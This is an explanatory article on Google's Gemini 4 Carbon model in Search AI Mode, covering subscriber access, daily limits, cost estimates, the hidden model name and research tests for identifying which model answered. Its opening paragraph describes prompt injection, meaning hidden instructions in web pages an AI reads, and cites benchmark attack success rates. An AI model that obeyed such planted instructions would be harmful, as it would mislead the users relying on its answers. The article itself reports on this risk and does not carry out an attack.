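Prompt injection means hiding instructions for an AI in material it will read, such as a web page. Of these risks, it is the most relevant to AI Mode, which reads pages that anyone can publish. Dan Petrovic's "I know kung-fu" page was a harmless example. According to ETV Bharat, none of the attacks in one industry benchmark worked on Carbon, while 0.7% worked on Argon. That is a good result, but people who want to manipulate search answers can keep inventing attacks the benchmark doesn't include.

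### Open to anyone who paid

On November 10, Google dropped the vetting. Anyone could now use Carbon by subscribing to Ultra or paying for the API, which lets developers run Google's models from their own programs. Businesses could use it too.

A few people outside cybersecurity had already tried Carbon. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, wrote that he had been testing it through an early access program for the Gemini app and had used it to build a version of the Atari game *Pitfall* from one prompt. Search Engine Roundtable quoted his post and Robby Stein's, in which Stein said he had been using Carbon inside Google.

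The Fairwind Program continued after the wider release. India TV's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon rolls out to developers and AI Ultra subscribers* describes a special version of Carbon that partners can use to find flaws, trace how several could combine into one attack, and produce tested fixes. Subscribers who pick "4 Carbon" in Search get the ordinary version.

### Pro subscribers got it only in Search

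Rajan Patel's November 15 reply did not make clear whether Google intended Carbon for all Pro subscribers. Google One's subscription page provides better evidence. By November 27, its FAQ listed Carbon in AI Mode as a benefit of the Pro plan, and "higher access" to it as a benefit of the Ultra plan.

Google probably intended Carbon for Pro subscribers generally, at least in countries where it offers the model in AI Mode. The page's Pro list includes Carbon, which agrees with Patel's reply and with what Gagan Ghotra saw in his account. It is much less likely that someone put Carbon in the list by mistake, although another part of the page mentions only Ultra.

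In the same list, Pro subscribers get Neon, not Carbon, in the Gemini app, Antigravity and AI Studio (Google's site for trying out and building with its models). Ultra subscribers get both models in all three. Google's later blog posts are consistent with this. So there is no good evidence that Pro subscribers could choose Carbon in the Gemini app or that they gained it in Antigravity in late November.

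Pro subscribers may still have used Carbon indirectly. Releasebot reproduces an interview that Google published on November 30, in which Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, described a feature called Orchestrator. Carbon plans a coding task, Hydrogen writes and tests the code, and Carbon steps back in if Hydrogen gets stuck. The interview doesn't mention which plans include Orchestrator. If Pro does, subscribers could be using Carbon for part of their work without being able to select it.

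Google has not extended Carbon to its cheapest paid plan, Google AI Plus, which costs $4.99 a month in the United States. Google says Pro subscribers can share their plan's AI features with up to five other people in their family group at no extra cost. If those features include the model menu in AI Mode, as many as six adults could use Carbon in Search for $20 a month.

### Why Ultra subscribers went first

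Google's statements about gradual release refer to cyber defenders and don't explain why it extended Carbon from Ultra to Pro subscribers. Patel's reply gave no reason either. Three explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

Safety is the weakest explanation for the delay. A staged release can help a company catch misuse while there are few users, but by November 10 anyone could pay a few dollars to use Carbon through the API, where attacks are far easier to automate than in a search box. An $80 difference in subscription price would not have kept a criminal away from the model. If safety tests had caused the delay, Google would have had more reason to hold back the API than AI Mode.

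Limited capacity is a more convincing explanation. Carbon's longer reasoning makes each answer more expensive to produce. Search Engine Journal reported in February that Google normally ran AI Mode on its lighter Flash models because of cost and speed. Ultra costs five times as much as Pro, so it almost certainly has fewer subscribers. Giving Carbon to Ultra subscribers a few days early would have let Google see how often people chose it before opening it to Pro subscribers. Google had also switched AI Mode's default model to Hydrogen on November 12, and its engineers may have wanted to finish that much bigger change first.

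This would also help explain why Pro subscribers got Carbon in Search but not elsewhere. A search answer is usually short, but a coding task in Antigravity can run for hours. Google also limits subscribers' daily use of Carbon in AI Mode, which makes the cost easier to predict.

There is also a commercial explanation. Google advertises Carbon as a reason to buy Ultra, and the Google One page opens by inviting readers to "unlock our strongest model." Keeping Carbon out of the Pro plan's other products protects that offer. But five days of exclusive access in AI Mode would have sold few subscriptions, since people pay by the month. It might also have annoyed anyone who upgraded on November 10 for that feature and found it in the $20 plan the following weekend.

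Capacity is therefore the best guess for the short delay in Search, while commercial reasons probably contribute to the continuing restriction in the app and Antigravity. Google may also have had no specific reason for the gap and followed a standard plan. When it introduced Argon on September 30, it said the consumer release would start with Ultra subscribers, but Search Engine Journal noted that Pro subscribers were included at release too. With Carbon, Google may have kept to the original order.

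### Earlier models went to both plans together

Carbon was the only one of these seven models that Ultra subscribers could use in AI Mode before Pro subscribers.

| Model | Arrival in AI Mode | Who got it first | Limits at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | Pro and Ultra together | United States |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Pro and Ultra together | United States |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 14, 2026 | Pro and Ultra together | English |
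| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | Pro and Ultra together | None reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | Pro and Ultra together | None reported |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10, 2026 | Ultra; Pro by November 15 | Supported countries |
| Gemini 4 Neon | December 3, 2026 | Pro and Ultra together | None reported |

The closest comparison is Gemini 3 Pro, which Google also introduced as its most intelligent model. It was the first new Gemini model to reach AI Mode on the day of its release, and TechInformed reported that Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States could select it immediately. Ultra cost $250 a month at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Although that was much more than it cost a year later, Google did not make $20 subscribers wait for the model. This is another reason to doubt that the Carbon delay was mainly an attempt to sell Ultra.

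The difference between the two releases may have more to do with how many models Google now has. A Pro subscriber without Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 would have missed that year's main upgrade. In November 2026, Pro subscribers already had Argon, which Google recommended for most work, and were about to get Hydrogen.

Non-subscribers have mostly received upgrades through new default models, such as Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and, more recently, Hydrogen. When Google added Argon and the two Flash models before it to the menu, only subscribers could use them.

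Even a launch for both plans doesn't reach every account at once. On the day Argon launched, the Search Engine Journal reporter still couldn't see it in a Pro account at 12:17 p.m. Eastern time. A Pro subscriber who couldn't find Carbon on November 15 would not have known whether the plan excluded it or the update hadn't arrived yet.

### Google's pages fell behind its products

Readers often couldn't settle the question from Google's own pages. Search Engine Journal checked the help page for AI Mode's model menu on August 14, September 2 and October 13, the days when 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Argon arrived. Each time, the page listed only "Pro" and "Fast", and described "Pro" as Gemini 3 Pro. On October 13, it was missing a model that had been in the menu for two months.

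Google updated the page much faster for Carbon. Free Press Journal found the model there on November 11, one day after Carbon reached Ultra subscribers. The problem was now on the pages where people choose a subscription.

On November 24, nine days after Patel's reply, the plan page on Google's Gemini website still listed Carbon in Search only under Ultra. Someone comparing plans there would have concluded that Carbon cost at least $99.99 a month, when the $19.99 plan already included it in AI Mode. The page also promoted Argon as the Pro plan's main model and did not mention Neon, although Google told Pro subscribers in a blog post that same day to select Neon in the app.

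The Google One page was more current by November 27, but it contradicted itself. The FAQ listed Carbon in AI Mode as part of the Pro plan, while a description of the model higher up listed it as available to Ultra subscribers. That description may refer to the Gemini app, where it would be correct, but the page didn't make that clear. The Pro plan summary near the top didn't mention Carbon, so Pro subscribers had to read the FAQ near the bottom to learn that their plan included it.

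A missing entry on the help page might stop a subscriber from noticing a new option, but an outdated plan page could lead someone to overpay by $80 a month. Existing subscribers can check the model menu in their own account, which is better evidence than any of these pages. Someone still choosing a plan can't check that menu and has to rely on what Google publishes.

### Did Carbon stay after Neon arrived?

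Google added Neon to AI Mode on December 3, about two weeks after introducing it, for both Pro and Ultra subscribers. Stein promised fast, direct answers, with links, to difficult questions that take several steps. Google had been recommending Carbon for such queries, which raises the question of whether Neon joined Carbon in the menu or replaced it.

Public sources don't establish whether Carbon stayed in AI Mode after Neon arrived. Search Engine Roundtable reported that subscribers should see Neon next to Hydrogen and called Carbon the previous subscriber-only model, but didn't say whether Carbon was still available. The post about 14 builders lists Carbon in AI Mode but not Neon, so Google probably wrote it before Neon arrived.

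Google hadn't announced the removal of Carbon, and it has kept older models when adding new ones. It kept Argon on the menu when it added Carbon, according to Free Press Journal. Google was also still selling Ultra partly on the promise of more Carbon in AI Mode. It would be surprising if Ultra subscribers had lost the model a week later.

Carbon probably remained in Pro subscribers' menu on December 3, since neither Stein nor Patel mentioned removing anything, but their access to it looks less secure than Ultra subscribers' access. Neon performs about as well as Carbon at a lower cost, and Google already gives Pro subscribers Neon instead of Carbon everywhere outside Search. Doing the same in AI Mode would be a simple way to save computing power.

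## Daily limits and the cost of a stronger model

Google limits how many questions Pro subscribers can ask Carbon in AI Mode each day. When Carbon reached Ultra subscribers, Free Press Journal reported from the help page that the limit can change with demand and with the subscriber's plan. Google doesn't seem to have published the limit for Pro or Ultra.

### Age, account and country

Carbon users in AI Mode must be at least 18, sign in with a personal Google account and be in a supported country. Google had similar account and country rules for Gemini 3 Pro in June, and specified an account "that you manage on your own", which presumably rules out accounts run by an employer, a school or a parent.

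The country rule can exclude many people. In June, AI Mode itself was available in every European Union country except France, but Google's list of countries for the stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, included the United Kingdom and no EU countries. Carbon's list may be longer, but anyone outside the United States should check it before paying for a plan to get Carbon.

### An allowance without a number

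Google describes the allowance in AI Mode only in general terms. 9to5Google listed the Pro plan's limits there as "Expanded", and Google One offers Ultra subscribers "higher access" to Carbon. A buyer can't tell how many more Carbon questions the more expensive plan allows.

Google's help page used to list daily limits for the Gemini app of up to 100 prompts with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Pro plan and up to 500 on Ultra. In May 2026 Google replaced such counts with an allowance based on computing power, which refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* now gives only multiples. Pro subscribers get four times the standard limit, which the page doesn't define, and Ultra subscribers get five or twenty times the Pro limit. App users can at least see what percentage of their allowance they have used, according to T3's *Google's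 huge Gemini changes just kicked in*.

It isn't clear whether AI Mode's daily limit counts questions or computing power. If it counts questions, asking Carbon for the current heat pump grant would use as much of the allowance as asking for a ten-year cost comparison, and each follow-up would probably count too. If it counts computing power, the grant question would use much less. Either way, a subscriber who expects to need Carbon later in the day is better off asking Hydrogen the easy questions.

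Gemini 3 Pro users who reached their limit could either upgrade or wait for the allowance to refresh, according to Google's June help page. The same rule probably applies to Carbon. For Pro subscribers, the upgrade is Ultra. Subscribers can also buy credits for extra use of Antigravity and Flow, Google's video tool, but Google doesn't name AI Mode among the products they can be used for.

Reaching the Carbon limit shouldn't lock anyone out of AI Mode, since Hydrogen is free to everyone. The June page didn't explain whether AI Mode switches to another model automatically at the limit, or whether the user would see the switch.

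Google doesn't seem to have said whether each member of a family group gets a full daily limit for Carbon in AI Mode, as they do for the daily limits in Google Photos. If the members share one allowance, adding five relatives to a Pro plan could leave each of them with very little.

### What an answer might cost

A Pro subscriber pays the same $19.99 whether they ask Carbon one question a month or a thousand, but Google has to pay to run the model each time. Google doesn't publish that cost. The best public guide to it is the price Google charges developers to use the same model through the API.

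Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Carbon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through November 30, and $4 and $20 from December 1. The lower prices were an introductory offer, so the increase doesn't mean Carbon became more expensive to run. Input is what the model reads, including the question, the earlier conversation and any web pages. Output includes Carbon's hidden reasoning as well as the answer. The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers* reports that Carbon isn't in the API's free tier.

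Google doesn't publish token counts for AI Mode, but suppose Carbon reads 30,000 tokens to compare ten years of heating costs and writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. At the November prices, the input would cost 6 cents and the output 3 cents, for a total of 9 cents. At the December prices, the same answer would cost 18 cents, so $19.99 would pay for about 111 such answers a month, or fewer than four a day.

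| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example | Answers for $19.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon, through November 30 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.09 | 222 |
| Carbon, from December 1 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.18 | 111 |
| Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.135 | 148 |
| Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.0675 | 296 |

The table uses the same number of tokens for every model, which understates the cost difference between Carbon and Hydrogen. In Willison's drawing test, Carbon produced nearly four times as many tokens as Hydrogen at the high thinking level. At December prices, Carbon's output for that drawing would cost about 41 cents and Hydrogen's about 4 cents. If Carbon produced 20,000 tokens instead of 3,000 for the heating comparison, the answer would cost 52 cents, and $19.99 would cover only 38 such answers.

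The example also treats the retrieved pages as ordinary input. When developers use Google Cloud's own search tool, the retrieved text is free, but each search costs 1.4 cents after the first 5,000 a month. For a developer past that threshold, the five searches in the original heat pump question would cost 7 cents, slightly more than the price of 3,000 tokens of Carbon's output. A hundred searches would cost $1.40. If AI Mode's fan-out sometimes uses hundreds of searches, as Nick Fox has said, choosing Carbon may account for only a small part of the cost of those answers.

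Follow-up questions can be cheaper. Developers who store text that the model has already processed pay a twentieth of the normal input price to reuse it. At December prices, that cuts the cost of 30,000 tokens from 12 cents to 0.6 cents. Google may do something similar in AI Mode, where a follow-up often draws on the same conversation and pages.

### Why the sum doesn't predict the limit

These are the prices developers pay, and Google's own costs may be much lower. Google sells Carbon at half the standard rate for jobs that can wait, which suggests that the standard price includes some margin. But the $19.99 has to cover the Gemini app, Antigravity and AI features in Gmail and Docs as well as search answers.

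The Gemini app's old limits allowed far more use than the subscription would buy at developer prices. At the example's token counts, using all 100 daily prompts for a month would have consumed about $288 worth of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most app prompts are probably smaller, and few people are likely to have used all 100 every day, so Google could set a high limit and cover the costs of heavy users with light users' subscriptions. It may do the same with Carbon, in which case the limit in AI Mode could be far higher than four questions a day.

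A limit is still useful to Google because a few people could use far more than they pay for, especially if they automated their questions. A daily limit also spreads out demand. If many subscribers choose Carbon on the same evening, Google needs enough computing power for all of them at once, however much they use during the rest of the month. Google can also lower the limit when the system is busy. This makes the plan harder for subscribers to rely on, because their allowance may change from one day to the next.

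### The complaints of early December

Ultra subscribers complained in early December that Google had cut their weekly allowance by 40%. They were complaining about Antigravity and the Gemini app, where many of them use Gemini for coding, not about AI Mode.

The dispute came after Antigravity's Varun Mohan announced early on December 1, Eastern time, that Google had reset everyone's Antigravity quota and removed Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash from that product's menu. EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026) noted that Mohan didn't state the size of the new allowance. TecnoAndroid's *Antigravity, Google rimuove Gemini 4 Argon e azzera le quote* counted this as the 18th reset since May 21. A reset normally helps users by refilling a quota they have partly spent, but this time some subscribers believed that Google had refilled a smaller quota.

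The 40% figure comes from one Reddit user. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reports that the user tracked new input, stored input and reasoning tokens, and weighted them by standard API prices. The user presumably estimated the full allowance by comparing that total with the percentage shown on Google's usage meter. On the more expensive Ultra plan, the estimate fell from about 2,200 units a week to about 1,300. The user put the cheaper Ultra plan at 325 units after the change. That is exactly a quarter of 1,300, which is also the ratio between the two plans' advertised limits, so the user may have calculated the figure instead of measuring it.

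McNeal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits*, relied on the same Reddit post and credited TechRadar, so the two articles aren't separate measurements. Other subscribers reported running out sooner, and some posted screenshots of five-hour limits used up in as little as nine minutes. Those reports make it more likely that something changed, but they can't confirm how large the change was, since a demanding coding job can use up a large allowance quickly.

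The end of the introductory prices might explain much of the drop. Google says it deducts Antigravity credits at standard API prices. If its quota meter also follows the prices developers pay, Carbon would have started using up the allowance twice as fast on December 1, even if Google had left the total unchanged. Someone who spent about two-thirds of the allowance on Carbon would then have measured a drop of roughly 40%. The price change can't explain the whole drop, because some users reported that Hydrogen, whose price hadn't changed, was also using up their quota faster.

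Losing the two older models may have made the problem worse. TechRadar reported that many users had relied on Gemini 3.8 Flash as an efficient model for routine work, and that Carbon uses about six times as much quota per step as Hydrogen. Users also claimed that Google counted its own background safety checks against their limits, and that the five-hour limit no longer stopped them from using too much of their weekly allowance on one task.

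Google had not publicly confirmed or explained a cut by December 6, according to *Google AI Ultra Users Report a 40% Cut to Weekly Limits* (Faisal, 2026). TechRadar had asked Google about the allowance, the five-hour limit and the safety checks, but had no answer when it published its article. Google probably reduced the quota for at least some Ultra subscribers, but 40% is one person's estimate, and only Google can say whether the cut applied to everyone.

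These reports don't show that the Carbon limit in AI Mode changed. Google states that each product has its own usage limits, and it has changed them separately before. Android Authority's *Google gives Antigravity users another major Gemini quota boost* (2026) reported that, after complaints about lower Pro limits in May, Google raised the Antigravity quota twice but did not change the wider Gemini limits. The products also measure use differently. Google (2025) ties Antigravity's quota to the "work done", so a complex coding task uses more of it than a simple one. AI Mode has a daily limit, but Google hasn't explained what unit it uses.

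Google could still reduce the AI Mode allowance for similar reasons, since its help page allows changes when capacity is short. Pro subscribers would have trouble proving a reduction. The Reddit user could compare token counts with a usage meter, but Google's June help page for AI Mode mentioned no meter. A subscriber using AI Mode might notice only that Carbon ran out earlier in the day.

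## The model name that disappeared from the header

AI Mode used to show the name of the selected Gemini model at the top of the page while the user read an answer. By the weekend of November 14 and 15, 2026, the header showed only "AI Mode", whichever model the user had picked. Subscribers could still choose a model from the menu in the "Ask anything" bar.

Users could once change models at the top of the page too. *Google updates AI Mode homepage with new model switcher, greeting* (Li, 2025) describes a drop-down menu in the top-left corner of the desktop version in December 2025. Google had just given Pro and Ultra subscribers a second menu behind the "plus" button, with the same two options, Auto and Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026 Google's help page still mentioned a separate drop-down, but by June Google was directing users only to the menu in the "Ask anything" bar. The name that disappeared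 in November may have been left over from the older drop-down, though nobody seems to have traced its history.

### What the menu still shows

A user might want to know which models their plan offers, which one they have selected, and which one wrote the answer they are reading. The menu lists the available models and presumably marks the selected one, as such menus normally do. Neither the menu nor the old header reliably showed which model wrote a particular answer.

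| What the user wants to know | Old header | New header | Model menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are available | No | No | Yes |
| Which model is selected | Yes | No | Yes, presumably |
| Which model wrote this answer | Not reliably | No | Not reliably |

Search Engine Roundtable described the missing name both as the model "used in AI Mode" and as the model the user had selected. These should normally be the same for a subscriber who picks Carbon and leaves it on, but they can differ if the subscriber picks Auto or changes models partway through a conversation. After a switch from Hydrogen to Carbon, the menu would show Carbon even when the subscriber scrolled up to an answer from Hydrogen. The old header probably had the same problem.

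The menu tells users which model answered if they pick one model and never change the setting. It doesn't do so with Auto, although Search Engine Journal called it "the only record of which model answered" in September.

### Patel's reply and the weeks after it

Rajan Patel called the removal "Intended" and added that Google was "thinking through the right way to bring back an indicator for your selected model." He didn't say why Google removed the name or when an indicator would return.

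No report up to December 5 mentions the model name returning to the header. When Neon reached AI Mode on December 3, Search Engine Roundtable published a screenshot of the menu with Neon next to Hydrogen, but wrote nothing about the header. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode*, the menu recommends Hydrogen for everyday help, Neon for deeper analysis and Carbon for the most complex work. Faisal's account is the best evidence that Carbon was still in the menu after Neon arrived.

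Google probably hadn't restored the model name to the header by early December. Search Engine Roundtable had reported the removal and covers even minor changes to AI Mode's design, so it would probably have noticed a widespread return of the name. Still, an article about a new model could easily leave out such a small change, and Google often shows these changes to some users first.

Patel's reply also makes the missing model name a clearer case than several other disappearances from Google's AI search features that autumn. In October, some AI Overviews about films and TV shows lacked the "AI Overview" label on desktop but had it on phones. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) suspected a bug because a bug had caused an earlier case of missing labels. In early November, one user lost the AI Mode button in a private Chrome window but still had it on other machines, according to Search Engine Roundtable.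 About ten days later, Glenn Gabe found a results page without the AI Mode tab and an AI Overview without its "Ask anything" box.

Barry Schwartz couldn't reproduce either of the November cases and thought they might be Google's usual tests on small groups of users. Search Engine Roundtable also reported a suspicion that Google was checking whether it earned more from ads without AI Mode on the page. Nobody at Google has publicly confirmed that.

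Other changes that month made AI Mode easier to reach. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search* (2026) reported a new sidebar on the desktop homepage for returning to recent AI searches. Schwartz's *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (2026) reported that the homepage's AI Mode button now switched between AI Mode and ordinary Search. All of these changes are hard to fit into one plan, and nothing public connects any of them to the missing model name.

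### When a missing name matters

The simplest possible problem is a forgotten setting, though nobody seems to have reported one. Google's June help page doesn't explain whether AI Mode keeps the selected model for the next visit. If it does, a subscriber who chose Carbon on Monday to compare ten years of heating costs might use it on Tuesday to look up a shop's opening hours. The answer would probably take longer and use up some of the daily allowance. If AI Mode returns to the default instead, the same person might ask Hydrogen a hard question while believing that Carbon was answering. Opening the menu would reveal either mistake, if the subscriber thought to check.

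Automatic model selection is much better documented. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google was already sending AI Mode's hardest questions to a stronger model in November 2025, and Free Press Journal reported that Auto was still in the menu a year later. Two questions in the same conversation could therefore go to models of very different ability without the user knowing. The old header would have shown the switch only if it changed with each answer, and there is no evidence that it did.

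The daily Carbon limit is documented, but a silent switch to another model when a subscriber reaches it is not. The missing name would matter most if AI Mode switched to Hydrogen automatically. Even then, a header that showed only the model the user had selected could be wrong.

Shared screenshots are a more practical problem because search specialists rely on them heavily. Gagan Ghotra's screenshots of answers without links, for example, raised the question of whether Gemini 3.8 Flash was responsible. A screenshot that included the old header showed at least the name of the selected model. The header no longer shows it, so readers have to trust whoever posted the screenshot to remember the setting correctly.

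People who measure how often AI Mode links to their websites have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In September, Search Engine Journal advised them to log the model name with every test, because a difference between results from 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash might not come from changes to the website. In October, its article *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* suggested asking Argon and 3.8 Flash the same series of questions and noting which model answered each time.

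Even without the header change, it was hard to tell why a site had lost links in AI Mode in November. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had begun a core update, a broad change to its search rankings, on November 10, two days before Hydrogen became the default. Either change could explain links lost that week. If the person checking had forgotten which model was selected, the loss could also come from using a different model than they thought.

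### The arguments for and against showing it

Google has given no reason for removing the name, so none of the arguments below should be taken as its motive.

One argument for leaving the name out is that it changes too often to be worth learning. Six new models reached AI Mode between August 14 and December 3. Some also disappear quickly. Search Engine Journal noticed that 3.7 Flash was missing from Robby Stein's screenshot of the menu on September 2, 19 days after it arrived.

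The current names don't explain much either. *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Monitorul de Galati, complained that the element names don't clearly indicate a model's speed or performance and form no obvious ranking. Argon is the heaviest of the four elements, and Google released that model first, but it scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Hydrogen scored 51 at its high thinking level. A header reading "4 Argon" would tell many users nothing useful about the model.

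But the newspaper complained that Google hadn't explained the differences well enough, and removing the name doesn't fix that. The short descriptions in the menu help more. A header that read "Carbon, for complex work" would be useful even to someone who had never heard of the model.

The best-known argument for simplicity comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote in early 2025, in a post that Willison reproduced, promising a return to "magic unified intelligence." Altman wanted to spare people the choice between models. AI Mode's subscribers still have to make that choice, and showing the name of the model they chose doesn't make it harder. His argument therefore supports removing the menu more than it supports removing the name.

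But people pay for particular models. In June, Google listed Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode among the benefits of the Ultra plan. On November 24, nine days after Patel's reply, Google's page about Search still advertised Hydrogen and Carbon by name and described Carbon as "our new frontier model in Search." A customer who subscribes because of that description has good reason to want to see whether Carbon is on. Nobody seems to have made this argument publicly about the header, but it follows from how Google sells its plans.

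Rapid model changes can also be a reason to show the name. PPC Land listed AI Mode's models, starting with a custom version of Gemini 2.0, under the heading "A model layer that changes without notice." If the model might be different next month, a user who notices the answers getting better or worse needs a name on the page more, even if it explains little.

The simplicity argument is fairly strong for people without a subscription, because they can't choose a model and most of them probably don't care that theirs is called Hydrogen. The case for showing the name is stronger for subscribers, who have a setting to keep track of and a limited allowance. Google could satisfy most of both groups by displaying a name only when someone has switched away from the default. Patel's reply suggests that Google also sees some value in an indicator.

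### What happened with GPT-5

OpenAI had a much more public dispute over hidden models in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A system that Altman called the "autoswitcher" decided how to handle each question, including whether to use a model that reasoned longer. Many users complained that the answers were worse and that they had lost older models they liked.

Altman responded the day after the launch in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. He said the autoswitcher had been broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber." He wrote that OpenAI would adjust how it chose between models, make it easier to turn on longer reasoning manually, and let ChatGPT Plus subscribers keep using an older model, GPT-4o. He also promised to make it "more transparent about which model is answering a given query."

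That last promise mattered because someone who got a poor answer on launch day couldn't easily tell whether GPT-5 was worse than expected or the autoswitcher had sent the question to the wrong model. Users needed to know which part of the system had written the answer, and a header reading "GPT-5" wouldn't have told them, since that was the name of the whole system.

OpenAI quickly gave people more control. The Decoder (2025) reported that it had added GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro to the main model selector and doubled usage limits for Plus and Team subscribers through the weekend. But from the following week, OpenAI planned to switch users automatically to smaller "mini" versions when they reached their message limits. The report didn't mention model names on individual answers, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had kept Altman's promise about transparency by then. The selector alone couldn't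 show which model had answered, because someone who had selected GPT-5 Thinking might be reading an answer from its mini version.

Google's change was much smaller. Subscribers kept their menu, no fault made the answers worse, and there seems to have been little public reaction beyond Ghotra's posts and Schwartz's article. Altman promised to show which model was answering, while Patel said only that Google was considering how to show which model the user had selected. If AI Mode replaced Carbon with Hydrogen at the daily limit, as ChatGPT did with its mini models, the indicator Patel described could still read "4 Carbon" above an answer from Hydrogen.

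## How to tell which model wrote an answer

The model menu is the most reliable guide to which model will answer, and nobody seems to have found it showing the wrong one. Users have to infer the model from the answer itself when they have only a screenshot, an earlier answer, or an answer to a question that went through Auto.

### Asking the model and timing it

When asked "Which model are you?", a language model can't find the answer by examining its own workings. It can only repeat a name that it learned in training or that appears in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before the user's question.

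In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models questions like this, 500 times each. The answers gave only the model family and the developer. Fewer than 5% of the answers to questions about details such as the model's size were right. A system prompt claiming that the model was Meta's LLaMA usually made other companies' models agree.

Models tend to name their developer correctly, but users already know that every model in AI Mode is a Gemini model from Google. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found that answers from a service run by Mistral named the company but didn't show which of two Mistral releases was running. Models can also get the developer wrong. Under the adversarial questioning in *STEMMA* (2026), those that did mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

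AI Mode can also search the web before it answers. If it finds an article about Hydrogen becoming the default, it might answer "Hydrogen" even when Carbon is selected. If it answers "Gemini 4 Carbon", that is still slight evidence for Carbon, since Google may put the correct name in the system prompt, but the menu is better evidence.

Speed is a more useful clue. Carbon was much slower than Hydrogen in Willison's drawing test, so if a hard question gets an answer in a few seconds, the answer probably didn't come from Carbon. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because Hydrogen may have run many searches or Google's servers may have been busy. Speed also doesn't help much in telling Carbon from Argon, because their speeds were much closer.

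Style is a weaker clue than it seems. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier researchers trained software to recognize models by their writing. It was right about 98% of the time when telling apart unrelated models, and about 80% when telling apart larger and smaller models in the same series. The software learned from a large collection of labeled answers, so a person looking at one answer would surely do worse. In AI Mode the models may also be working from the same pages, which made their answers nearly identical in Dan Petrovic's test.

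### Comparing many answers

Researchers have developed better tests, mainly for customers of companies that resell access to AI models and might quietly substitute a cheaper one. These tests rely on habits that show up only over many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic method:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
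2. Send every prompt several times to a known copy of the model and to the unknown service, with the same settings.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set, and how similar they are between the two sets.
4. Work out how large a difference could arise by chance. One way is to shuffle the answers between the two sets, say 1,000 times, and repeat the measurement. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the service probably isn't running the same model in the same way.

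The measure in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The known model answers "apple" 80% of the time and "mango" 20%, while the unknown service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the known model match with probability 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), two from the service match with probability 0.5, and one from each also match with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. If the model and the service gave each answer at the same rate, the MMD would be zero apart from sampling noise.

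Long answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues compared two answers by counting the positions where both had the same token. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 didn't match the originals.

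The test caught every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four. That exception matters here because Carbon and Hydrogen also belong to the same family.

Newer tests use much simpler questions. Parikh asked 94 models to name a bird, a smell, a villain and so on, in one word. Most models give the popular answer, but a model that answers "petrichor" when the others answer "lavender" tends to do so again. To identify an unknown service, Parikh calculated how likely each model was to give the service's answers, and chose the most likely one. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model 92.5% of the time.

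*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the test could usually distinguish models from the same family. If a service switches between two models, the test can also estimate the share of answers each one writes. In simulations where each model wrote half the answers, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by less than 2 points with 500.

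A service that mixes models can still defeat some tests. Cai and colleagues tried the 2024 method on a service that used a compressed copy of the model for a fifth of its answers. The test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest one. A compressed copy is much closer to the original than Hydrogen is to Carbon, so it is harder to detect. But Cai and colleagues concluded more generally that no software test works reliably against a provider determined to avoid detection.

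### Why AI Mode is harder to test

All these tests compare an unknown service with a known model under similar conditions. A developer can roughly match those conditions through an API, but an AI Mode user sees only the finished answer. Google doesn't seem to have published the system prompt or thinking level it uses in AI Mode.

Those hidden settings can make one model look like two. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to models without changing the models. The 2024 test then wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and a newer text-based test did so 53% of the time. The paper's own test offers the model several equivalent tools, such as different calendar apps, and records which it picks. It was wrong 7% of the time, but AI Mode users can't give the model tools to choose from.

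A change in thinking level can also look like a change of model. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning had changed. If Google lowered Carbon's thinking level at a busy time, a test like this could easily flag Carbon as a different model.

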